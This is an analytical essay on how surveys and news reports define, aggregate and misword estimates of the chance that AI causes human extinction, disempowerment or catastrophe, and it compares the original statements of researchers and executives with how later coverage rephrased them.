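The median was 10%, compared with 30% for Bensinger's second question. A definition this broad should have given a higher number, because Bensinger's question leaves out deliberate misuse of AI. One of the organisers suggested that some respondents may have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, since people often don't read the clarifications in surveys. This is plausible and would lower the average, but nobody went back to ask the respondents.

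There are at least two other explanations for the gap. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the earlier survey, and those five gave a mean of 80% on his second question. Leaving them out lowers the overall mean from 40% to 35%, which explains a modest part of the gap. The earlier survey also offered a menu of probabilities, with 14 options below 10% and two above 90%, while Bensinger left a blank space. Menus and examples can change the answers people give. In a study of the general public connected with a later forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk ranged from 5% down to one in 15 million, depending on which example probabilities people saw or whether they had to answer in odds or percentages.

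Whatever respondents meant, at least one prominent account reported their answers as a chance of extinction. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on Scott Alexander's widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, first reports the median correctly as a 10% chance of AI-related catastrophe. Its list of takeaways then gives a roughly 10% chance that "unaligned AI will result in human extinction".

The new wording narrows the outcome, because the definition included futures in which humanity survives. It also narrows the cause, because respondents assumed that an AI catastrophe had happened and divided the probability among several scenarios, which included wars between humans and deliberate misuse. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems are to blame. Multiplying this by the 10% estimate gives 5% for those scenarios, although medians of separate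 questions can't strictly be multiplied. That 5% also includes outcomes other than extinction, since one of the three scenarios only requires humanity to permanently lose "some influence over the future".

Alexander probably used "extinction" as a convenient short word for the bad outcome. He must have known that a catastrophe need not involve extinction, because his post describes a dictatorship that uses AI to entrench itself forever. The slip follows an explanation near the top of the post, where he glossed existential catastrophe as "eg human extinction", which is a correct example but an incomplete definition.

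### "Extinction or permanent human disempowerment"

In February 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed attendees before the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of prominent people who work on existential risk. It combined two outcomes in one question, asking for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

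The 25% is a threshold figure that covers two very different events. The question also doesn't name a cause, so the figure isn't strictly about AI. Most attendees surely had AI in mind, but one, who thought that "full extinction is fairly hard", said most of their probability came from scenarios such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

Another respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that disempowerment may not mean the future will be bad. If someone's 25% consisted of 8% for extinction and 17% for disempowerment, their graded figure could be from 8% to 25%, depending on how much value they thought would be lost through disempowerment.

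Two other attendees avoided this problem by defining disempowerment more narrowly. One wouldn't use the word if humans' considered preferences still strongly influenced what happens, "even if humans as they exist today aren't around", which a literal reader might call extinction. The other reserved it for futures that preserve few or none of our values, excluding those in which we deliberately hand over control to successors who share many of them. By either definition, disempowerment is nearly always a great loss. The respondent who answered below 10% used the word for any loss of control, whatever happens next.

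No published retelling seems to present the 25% as a chance of extinction. The closest is a comment under the results, in which the commenter argued that the survey understated how widely estimates of AI risk vary, citing tournament forecasts of AI extinction that ran from about one in a million to 37%. Some of the apparent difference comes from comparing forecasts of extinction alone with answers that also count disempowerment, though the disagreement may well be that wide.

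In the same thread, someone asked another commenter for the chance of human extinction in the next ten years. The commenter put the chance of an AI takeover in that time at about 35%, and mostly agreed with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time. Together, these figures give a roughly 9% chance of extinction, but Greenblatt's estimate includes extinction up to 300 years after the takeover.

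The survey's 25% also can't be generalised to all AI safety researchers. The organisers invited people who already took existential risk seriously, and the results include only those who agreed to publication. One critic thought the guest list drew disproportionately from one intellectual cluster and guessed that it represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted the point about guest selection, given the event's purpose.

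A poll on the Effective Altruism Forum listed eleven scenarios, ranging from astronomical suffering to greater inequality among people who are all much better off. Respondents chose the mildest one they would still count as doom. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment.

Unlike the majority, the person who ran the poll counted disempowerment without mass loss of life as doom. Given AGI, they put the chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life at 15%, and the chance of disempowerment without such a catastrophe at 60%. Their p(doom) is therefore 15% under the majority's definition and about 75% under their own.

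Twelve people gave a probability for the catastrophe. The median was 15%, the same as for disempowerment. The pollster concluded that the median p(doom) was 15%, since the typical voter left disempowerment out. The voters were few and may have differed between questions, so neither the 80% nor the 15% can be generalised to a larger group. But the poll shows that a sizeable share of even this small, well-informed readership would leave out disempowerment, which the summit question deliberately included.

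### Questions about extinction alone

Asking about extinction separately avoids this guesswork. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could revise their forecasts. They gave separate probabilities for extinction and for catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For AI by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 0.38% for extinction and 2.13% for catastrophe, more than five times as high. The AI experts' median for extinction was 3%.

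Despite its name, the tournament didn't include a question about existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. When a reader wondered why, one of the people who wrote up the AI results guessed that extinction and mass death were easier to define precisely. An estimate for existential risk could fall between the estimates for those two, as the reader had assumed, or it could be higher than both, because a bloodless and permanent AI takeover would count as neither extinction nor mass death.

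Superforecasters and experts disagreed even when the questions were clear. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. It is also not yet clear which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and even a large difference in accuracy on those questions would have been weak evidence about extinction by 2100.

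A follow-up project in 2023 recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the worried group's final median estimate of the chance of an "existential catastrophe" from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptical group's was 0.12%.

The project defined "existential catastrophe" more narrowly than a reader of Bostrom would expect. It counted only extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future without meeting any of these conditions. The researchers had wanted something closer to Ord's definition, but couldn't find satisfactory criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia or the destruction of potential. One reader thought the project's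 definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe they expected from AI, because the economy would probably boom after a takeover and the AI systems would probably keep some people alive. So the 20% is close to an extinction figure but sounds broader, whereas Alexander's post made a threshold figure sound like an extinction figure.

The same participants gave much closer estimates for a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years. The set included extinction, major falls in population and very low wellbeing, and the median estimates were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. This convergence cannot be attributed to the wider definition alone, because the period also became more than ten times as long. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that the sceptics spread their probability fairly evenly over the thousand years, while the worried group put most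 of theirs before 2100.

More recent panels have tended to use death tolls. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers from May and June 2026, none of them about extinction. The experts' median forecasts depend heavily on the size of the event and how fast AI improves by 2030.

| Event | AI progress by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
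| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | Not specified | 62% | Not given |
| An AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity | Slow | 1% | 2% |
| An AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity | Rapid | 5% | 10% |

Other studies use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. In *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". These figures are therefore closer in kind to the first row of the table than to the other two, and none of them implies that humanity is likely to die out.

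*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey on national security by the Institute for Security and Technology, asked about control and deaths separately. A third of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Separately, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills ten million people or more by 2050. Both figures are shares of respondents, though they are easy to mistake for probabilities of doom. The 40% would be the same whether those people put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or at 95%.

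## The AI Impacts surveys and the "5% chance of extinction"

The survey figure most often reported in the news comes mostly from people who don't work on AI safety. AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading machine-learning conferences four times, and journalists usually report the result as a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction. The 5% is a median threshold figure, and the question that first produced it mentions extinction only as an example.

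### Five outcomes that share 100%

For this question, respondents must assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then predict its long-run impact on humanity by dividing 100% among five outcomes. The best is "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, and the worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other three are "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad".

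Respondents have to decide what else counts as extremely bad. One might include a war that kills a billion people, while another might include only human extinction. They are also told to assume that somebody will eventually build such machines, so someone who doubts this might put the overall risk much lower than their answer.

The first survey, in 2016, went to 1,634 authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 replied. The second, described in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), went to about 4,271 authors from the same conferences, and 738 replied. For the third, in October 2023, AI Impacts added three conferences and a journal and offered everyone $50. Of the 18,459 people it could reach, 2,778 replied. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) first reported those results in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The journal version,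 by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, came out in October 2025 and also covers the 2022 survey.

In 2016 the median was 20% for the best outcome and 5% for the worst. The later results, with those for 2023 taken from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), were:

| Outcome | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely good | 10% | 24% | 10% | 23% |
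| On balance good | 20% | 26% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |

The median for the worst outcome has been 5% in all three surveys. A separate team asked 524 researchers a similar question in 2019 and found a median of 2%.

In 2022 the mean for the worst outcome was nearly three times the median, because opinions varied so much. A quarter of respondents gave it no chance and 48% gave it at least a 10% chance, which leaves about a quarter in between, where the median lies. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reported that 9% of respondents gave it at least a 50% chance, up from 3% in 2016. Those respondents alone account for at least 4.5 of the 14 percentage points in the 2022 mean.

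AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but doesn't appear to have published the results. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer surveys in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied that they should be out soon. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still described them as "coming soon" in October 2025. So the latest published answers date from October 2023, before most of the recent advances in AI.

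### An expected loss from the same answers

The question doesn't ask how much value each outcome would keep, so a graded figure requires five assumed values. Suppose the outcomes are worth 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, from best to worst. The 2022 means then give an expected value of

$$0.24(1) + 0.26(0.7) + 0.18(0.4) + 0.17(0.1) + 0.14(0) \approx 0.51$$

Measured against the extremely good outcome, about 49% of the value is lost. (The means add up to 99% because of rounding. If the missing point belongs to the best outcome, the loss is 48%.)

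The same survey answers therefore give 49% as a graded figure, 14% as a mean threshold figure and 5% as a median threshold figure. None of these is the chance that everyone dies. The worst outcome contributes only 14 of the 49 points. "On balance bad" contributes 15, and the neutral and moderately good outcomes together contribute another 19 because they fall short of the best.

The calculation has to use means rather than medians. Expected value is a weighted sum, so if everyone uses the same five values, averaging the individual graded figures gives the same result as calculating the graded figure from the average answers. This doesn't generally hold for medians, and the five medians from 2022 add up to only 60%.

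The values are invented, and other reasonable choices change the result a great deal.

| Assumption | Values, best to worst | Loss on 2022 means | Loss on 2023 means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 49% | 47% |
| Only the worst outcome loses most of the value | 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0 | 30% | 25% |
| Only the best outcome is worth much | 1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.01, 0 | 72% | 73% |
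| The worst outcome is far worse than extinction | 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, −1 | 63% | 56% |

The two columns also give different impressions of whether researchers became less worried between 2022 and 2023. The mean probability of the worst outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the median didn't change. The graded figure fell by seven points with one set of values and hardly changed with another.

The choice of baseline matters even more here than the values do. Respondents were judging the impact of AI, so the neutral outcome, in which AI makes little difference, is at least as natural a baseline as the best outcome. In the first example, the neutral outcome is worth 0.4 and the expected value is 0.51. The loss relative to the neutral outcome is about −28%, so the average respondent expects AI to make the future better.

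### Asking about extinction or disempowerment

AI Impacts knew that "extremely bad" was vague. In 2022 it added two questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and in 2023 it added a third. Each respondent who reached this part of the 2023 survey saw one of the three, chosen at random.

| What the question asks about | 2022 median | 2023 median | 2023 mean | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
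| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | Not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second row is odd because losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than the disaster itself. AI Impacts suggested that this might be noise, since different people answered each question, or that a more specific story may sound more plausible. Noise was a good explanation in 2022, when only about 150 people saw each question, but it's a weaker one now that the same gap has appeared between groups of 1,321 and 661 people. The medians exaggerate the gap, though. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small difference in the share answering at least 10%, from just under half on one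 question to just over half on the other, was enough to double the median.

AI Impacts could use the new questions to answer anyone who suspected that respondents had mostly used the old worst category, "extremely bad", for milder disasters. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, pointed out that the more explicit questions had medians of 5% and 10%, no lower than before. She guessed that much of the "extremely bad" category referred to disasters on the level of human extinction. Grace and colleagues write that the 2023 results "might suggest" a similar conclusion.

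The reply is evidence that respondents weren't thinking mainly of misinformation or unemployment, because a question that leaves those out should then have had a much lower median. But similar medians don't prove that people had the same futures in mind both times, and the means don't match. In 2023 the mean was 9% for "extremely bad" and between 14% and 19% for the explicit questions. If such a disaster requires high-level machine intelligence and always counts as extremely bad, it can't be more likely than an extremely bad outcome, yet its mean estimate was higher.

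Dividing 100% among five outcomes may leave less for each, or naming a disaster may make it seem more likely. Some respondents may also have classed permanent disempowerment as only "on balance bad", like the summit attendee who thought it might not be bad at all. If so, the two kinds of question cover different futures, and we can't use one to interpret the other. Comparing each person's two answers would be a better test than comparing medians, and AI Impacts has published the anonymised data.

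The explicit questions also can't show how many respondents expect literal extinction, because they combine it with disempowerment, as the summit question did. AI Impacts now concedes this, and says in its FAQ that some evidence points to a low share for literal extinction, because some respondents wrote in other risks and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. It adds that shortening the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

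Surveys that ask about extinction alone don't settle the matter either. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%. This is hard to compare with AI Impacts' 5%, because Grace and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the tournament's figure, and the two groups of experts were recruited differently.

### How the 5% was reported

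AI Impacts shortened the question before journalists did. Its 2023 results page lists the three explicit questions under the heading "Human extinction", and the corresponding heading in the journal article is a question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. AI Impacts was more careful in its announcement, where it wrote "human extinction or similar".

In January 2024 the qualification often disappeared. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, presents a threshold figure as an extinction figure, and the article's first sentence gives a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". This mixes up two questions, because the median answer to the one about losing control was 10%. Gizmodo also reported that roughly half of the optimists, those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, saw a "non-zero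 possibility" of extinction. But 48% of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so the share above zero was probably higher.

BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers Sets The Chances Of AI Causing Human Extinction* attributed a 5% chance of extinction to "over 1,500" researchers. That count probably comes from the 58%, or about 1,560 people, who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Many of them gave much more than 5%, and the question wasn't only about extinction. Further down, the article quoted the paper's abstract at length, including the phrases "extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction" and "outcomes as bad as human extinction", so a careful reader could have corrected the first paragraph.

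The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) reported the number more accurately. It kept "or greater" and the condition that AI first becomes smarter than humans, and it correctly attributed the view to a majority of respondents. The headline still uses "extinction", but the article refers to an "extinction-level event", which is closer to the original.

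Other outlets confused the median with the mean. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* kept the full wording about disempowerment but called the 5% median a "mean prediction". IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called it an "average estimate" and presented it as a relief that the figure was "only" 5%. A post quoted in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief (2024) gave the actual mean, 16%, as the average AI researcher's chance that AI causes extinction. Readers could therefore have seen the average researcher's chance of extinction reported as both 5% and 16% in the same month, although both figures also covered disempowerment.

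Some reports make a different mistake and present the probability as a share of respondents. Astral Codex Ten did this with the 2016 results, writing that 5% of the experts "predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome", and the technology news site Decrypt did it with the 2023 results. Grace warned against this reading in March 2023 and noted that it would be much less alarming. A median of 5% means that at least half of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of 5% or more. In 2023, 58% of them did, so reporting that share as 5% understated it more than tenfold. This mistake makes researchers sound less worried, whereas replacing "extinction or disempowerment" with "extinction" makes the outcome sound worse.

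People kept citing the question about losing control for even longer. In a 2023 presentation, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that "humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". This keeps the median and the cause but leaves out disempowerment, and it doesn't mention that only 162 people had answered the question. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* quoted Harris accurately but left the 10% out of the headline, which would therefore be true even if half of researchers put the chance at one in a million.

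### Objections to the framing and the funding

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of the questions took the perspective of people worried about existential risk, and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

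The explicit questions address part of Dietterich's objection, because their wording doesn't include the assumption about high-level machine intelligence and their medians are no lower. They address less of van Erven's, because although one names loss of human control as a cause, none describes how that would lead to extinction or disempowerment.

Refusals like Dietterich's may also bias the results. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. If all of them had given the worst outcome less than 5%, the share giving it at least 5% would have fallen from 58% to 49%, and the median would have been just below 5%. This assumption is extreme, since many of them were probably just busy. The calculation also leaves out the much larger number of people who never opened the survey, whose views nobody knows.

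AI Impacts has some evidence that the result wasn't caused by worried researchers being more likely to take part. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. Only about a tenth of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or very little about these impacts, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

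Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, raised two other concerns: the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and busy senior people may be less likely to reply. She was right about the second, since authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond. This seems to have made little difference, because 59% of the highly cited authors who responded gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The data don't show what researchers at the ethics conferences would have answered.

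The complaint about funding is harder to test. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity, and some researchers suspect that this influenced the questions. Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please funders, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. This argument about incentives can't rule out an unconscious influence on the choice of questions. But the article identifies no result that the funding changed, and the full questionnaire is public.

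Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and the survey's results support him. In 2023 the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the forecast for every occupation didn't reach 50% until 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the answers to two versions of nearly the same question were 69 years apart. AI Impacts accepts that experts' predictions are inconsistent and says people should treat them as rough estimates.

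## How news reports word individual estimates

Journalists who covered the AI Impacts surveys could look up the exact question, but one person's estimate is often just a sentence from an interview or a social media post. Later reports tend to keep the number and reword the rest.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave an unusually clear figure in September 2026. His colleague Jacob Coxon had just resigned and warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's reply. He agreed that AI "could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Here "it" can only sensibly mean AI killing all humans, so this is an extinction figure.

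CNBC's headline the next day gave a more than 10% chance of AI "killing all humans", which is accurate but omits the ten-year period. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* also name the event. Fox Business also quoted a follow-up in which Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

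News reports sometimes changed an estimate's deadline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers sound scientific without any data behind them, but she gives Hubinger's figure as the chance that AI will "destroy us by 2030". She may have merged his "next decade" with Coxon's "end of the decade". Hubinger's ten years run to 2036, and if the risk were spread evenly over them, a 10% chance would imply a little over 4% by the end of 2030.

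### Vague outcomes that acquire a name

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been far less specific a year earlier. When Jim VandeHei, the head of Axios, asked him on stage for his p(doom), Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The 25% is a threshold figure, but he didn't say how bad an outcome must be to count. A permanent dictatorship would surely count, even though people would survive it.

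Taken literally, his two answers leave no probability for a mediocre future, though he was probably speaking loosely. If "really well" means no loss, his graded figure is 25% times the fraction of value lost when things go badly. That could be anything up to 25% if no outcome is worse than extinction.

Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports Amodei's words correctly but defines p(doom) as the probability that things go badly with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity". A reader who relies on that definition will take the 25% as a chance of extinction. That reading has some basis, since VandeHei did ask for a p(doom). But Amodei answered in his own words, and a social media post with the clip paraphrased the question as the chance that AI "ends in disaster".

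Other outlets named outcomes that Amodei had not specified. Windows Central linked the 25% to job losses in its headline and then, in the article, called it a 25 percent chance of "AI dooming us all". Amodei mentioned neither in his answer, though he had separately predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* kept his words in the headline, but the article interpreted them as threats to "societal systems", existential risks, badly misused AI and runaway outcomes. This list is the journalist's sensible guess at what he meant, and people could survive much of what is on it.

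News reports have mostly kept a vague description of Amodei's older range of 10 to 25%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives it as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome". The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of AI incidents. Its summary *Anthropic CEO Warns of Existential AI Risks and Imminent Superhuman Capabilities* (2026), which it labels as AI-generated, gives the range as the chance of "catastrophic harm" if nobody regulates AI properly. With that condition, Amodei's overall estimate could be well below 10% if he thought good regulation was likely and would work. Axios doesn't mention the condition.

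Bengio's 20% comes from a July 2023 interview with ABC News in Australia. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him as saying, "I got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic." He combined several inputs, including a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a better than even chance that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity at scale. Those two multiply to more than 25%, so he presumably thought that some such attacks would fall short of a catastrophe. Both could happen without everyone dying, and some of the danger comes from human misuse.

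In 2024, Wayne Williams wrote in TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* that Hinton sees a 10% chance that AI will "wipe us out in the next 20 years" and that Bengio "raises the figure to 20%". This wording turned Bengio's estimate into a chance of extinction and added Hinton's time limit. One paragraph earlier, Williams had defined p(doom) more broadly, as the chance that AI takes over the planet or does something to destroy us.

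### The 10 to 20% of Hinton and Musk

Hinton and Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, have each given a range of 10 to 20% more than once, but not always for the same event.

A journalist who describes Musk's range of 10% to 20% as a chance of extinction may be right, depending on the interview. At a conference in March 2024, Musk was talking about extinction when he said there was "some chance that it will end humanity" and that he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance was about 10% or 20%. In Riyadh that October, he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad", which could mean many things besides extinction. Reilly reports in The Spectator that when Senator Ted Cruz asked Musk in 2025 how likely AI was to annihilate humanity, Musk answered 20%, "maybe 10 per cent", within five to ten years.

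Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), reporting the Riyadh remark in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*, quoted the vague phrase "goes bad" in the headline without interpreting it. The Hans India's *Elon Musk Warns of 10-20% Chance of AI Threat to Humanity* made the March remark milder. It describes a 10 to 20% chance of AI "posing a threat", but a threat is already a chance of harm, and Musk had been talking about the harm itself. The article later quotes him on the end of humanity.

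Hinton at first avoided giving a number. In March 2023, a CBS interviewer asked him for the chances of AI "just wiping out humanity" and told him he could laugh the question off. Hinton laughed, put the chances somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, and added that it was "not inconceivable". News articles repeated that phrase without its context, and *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* later gave the full exchange.

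By June 2024 Hinton had two estimates. He told METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that he personally put the existential threat above 50%. He said he didn't usually give that figure because other people thought the threat was lower, and that taking everyone's opinion into account gave about 10 to 20%. His best-known range therefore began, at least partly, as an informal average of people's views, and those people may not all have meant the same event. The book's quotation page includes only the figure above 50%, which it labels as personal.

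In 2025, Hinton returned to CBS and spoke about AI taking control. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Nolan quotes him giving a "10% to 20% chance that these things will take over", which Hinton called a wild guess. Hinton said he happened to agree with Musk, who a year earlier had cited him for the same range, but as the chance that AI would end humanity. People might survive a takeover, so the two men agree only if nearly every takeover would kill everyone. More likely, neither was distinguishing carefully between takeover and extinction.

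TechSpot correctly reported Hinton's CBS figure as the chance of AI taking control away from humans. Storyboard18 also accurately reported a December 2025 CNN interview in which Hinton repeated the range for AI taking over the world. But in September 2026 Axios described the range as a "10%–20% chance that AI causes human extinction".

Axios may not have introduced that change. Hinton had also given the range on BBC radio in December 2024, and Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat* reported it as the chance that AI could wipe out humanity within 30 years. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives almost the same version. The Madhyamam article puts only "10% to 20%" in quotation marks, so it is unclear whether the reference to wiping out humanity was Hinton's or the reporter's.

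In September 2026, the BBC asked Hinton whether the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years was above 10%. He replied that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as quoted by Semafor. Dong Jing (董静) reported this accurately in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?") on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, but the summary above the article states that Hinton believes the probability exceeds 10%, which was the interviewer's suggestion.

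If Hinton still puts the chance of AI takeover at 10 to 20% over the same period, and AI would kill everyone only after taking over, his answer implies that at least half of takeovers would end in extinction. This inference is unreliable, since he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just giving you their gut feeling".

### Ten reports compared

The table compares ten reports with seven statements by these five people.

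| Speaker and date | Exact words | Later wording | Kind before | Kind after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI "could kill all humans"; ">10% within the next decade" | CNBC: more than 10% for "killing all humans" | Extinction | Extinction |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | As above | Shendruk: AI will "destroy us by 2030" | Extinction | Extinction, with an earlier deadline |
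| Amodei, September 2025 | "25% chance that things go really, really badly" | Windows Central: 25% for "AI dooming us all" | Threshold, undefined | Sounds like extinction |
| Amodei, September 2025 | As above | Axios: 25% for "really, really badly" | Threshold, undefined | Unchanged |
| Bengio, July 2023 | "20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic" | TechRadar: 20% that AI will "wipe us out" | Threshold | Extinction |
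| Hinton, 2025 | "10% to 20% chance that these things will take over" | TechSpot: 10 to 20% for AI taking control | Threshold | Threshold |
| Hinton, 2025 | As above | Axios: 10–20% that AI "causes human extinction" | Threshold | Extinction |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate" | Dong's summary: above 10% | Extinction | Extinction, with a higher number |
| Musk, March 2024 | "some chance that it will end humanity"; "about 10% or 20%" | The Hans India: 10–20% for "AI Threat to Humanity" | Extinction | Threshold, undefined |
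| Musk, October 2024 | "could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad" | Quiroz-Gutierrez: 10% to 20% that AI "goes bad" | Threshold, undefined | Unchanged |

Three of the ten news reports make a threshold figure read like an extinction figure, although Axios may have been referring to Hinton's radio interview. One makes an extinction figure read like a threshold figure. Two keep the outcome but change the deadline or the number, and the other four keep both the number and the kind of figure.

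These proportions can't show how common the errors are, because the examples were hand-picked, and some were chosen because their wording had changed. No systematic study of the coverage appears to exist. A useful one would take a random sample of stories that mention someone's estimate and trace each back to the original recording or post.

### Shortened lists and narrow definitions

Journalists sometimes report only the worst of several outcomes that a speaker names. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, also responded to Coxon's resignation, writing that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Axios printed the whole sentence, but Fortune (2026) ended the quotation at "extinction".

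News reports worded a warning from Bengio similarly. The headline of TNW's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* gives the danger as extinction within a decade, while the article also mentions the destruction of democratic institutions and treats extinction as the worst case. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, also mentions extinction and ten years.

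None of these three shortened warnings includes a probability, so the omission is less serious. If AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad, it could still cause extinction. When an estimate includes a percentage, shortening it can make it false. The person in the worked example at the start gives a 20% chance to extinction or a takeover that people survive. Leaving out the takeover but keeping the 20% would overstate their estimate of the chance of extinction fourfold. Survey headlines that dropped "disempowerment" made this kind of cut.

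Words in quotation marks in a headline may not be the speaker's own. In May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio calls this "a statement I never made", to the BBC or anyone else. The headline was about his feelings rather than a probability.

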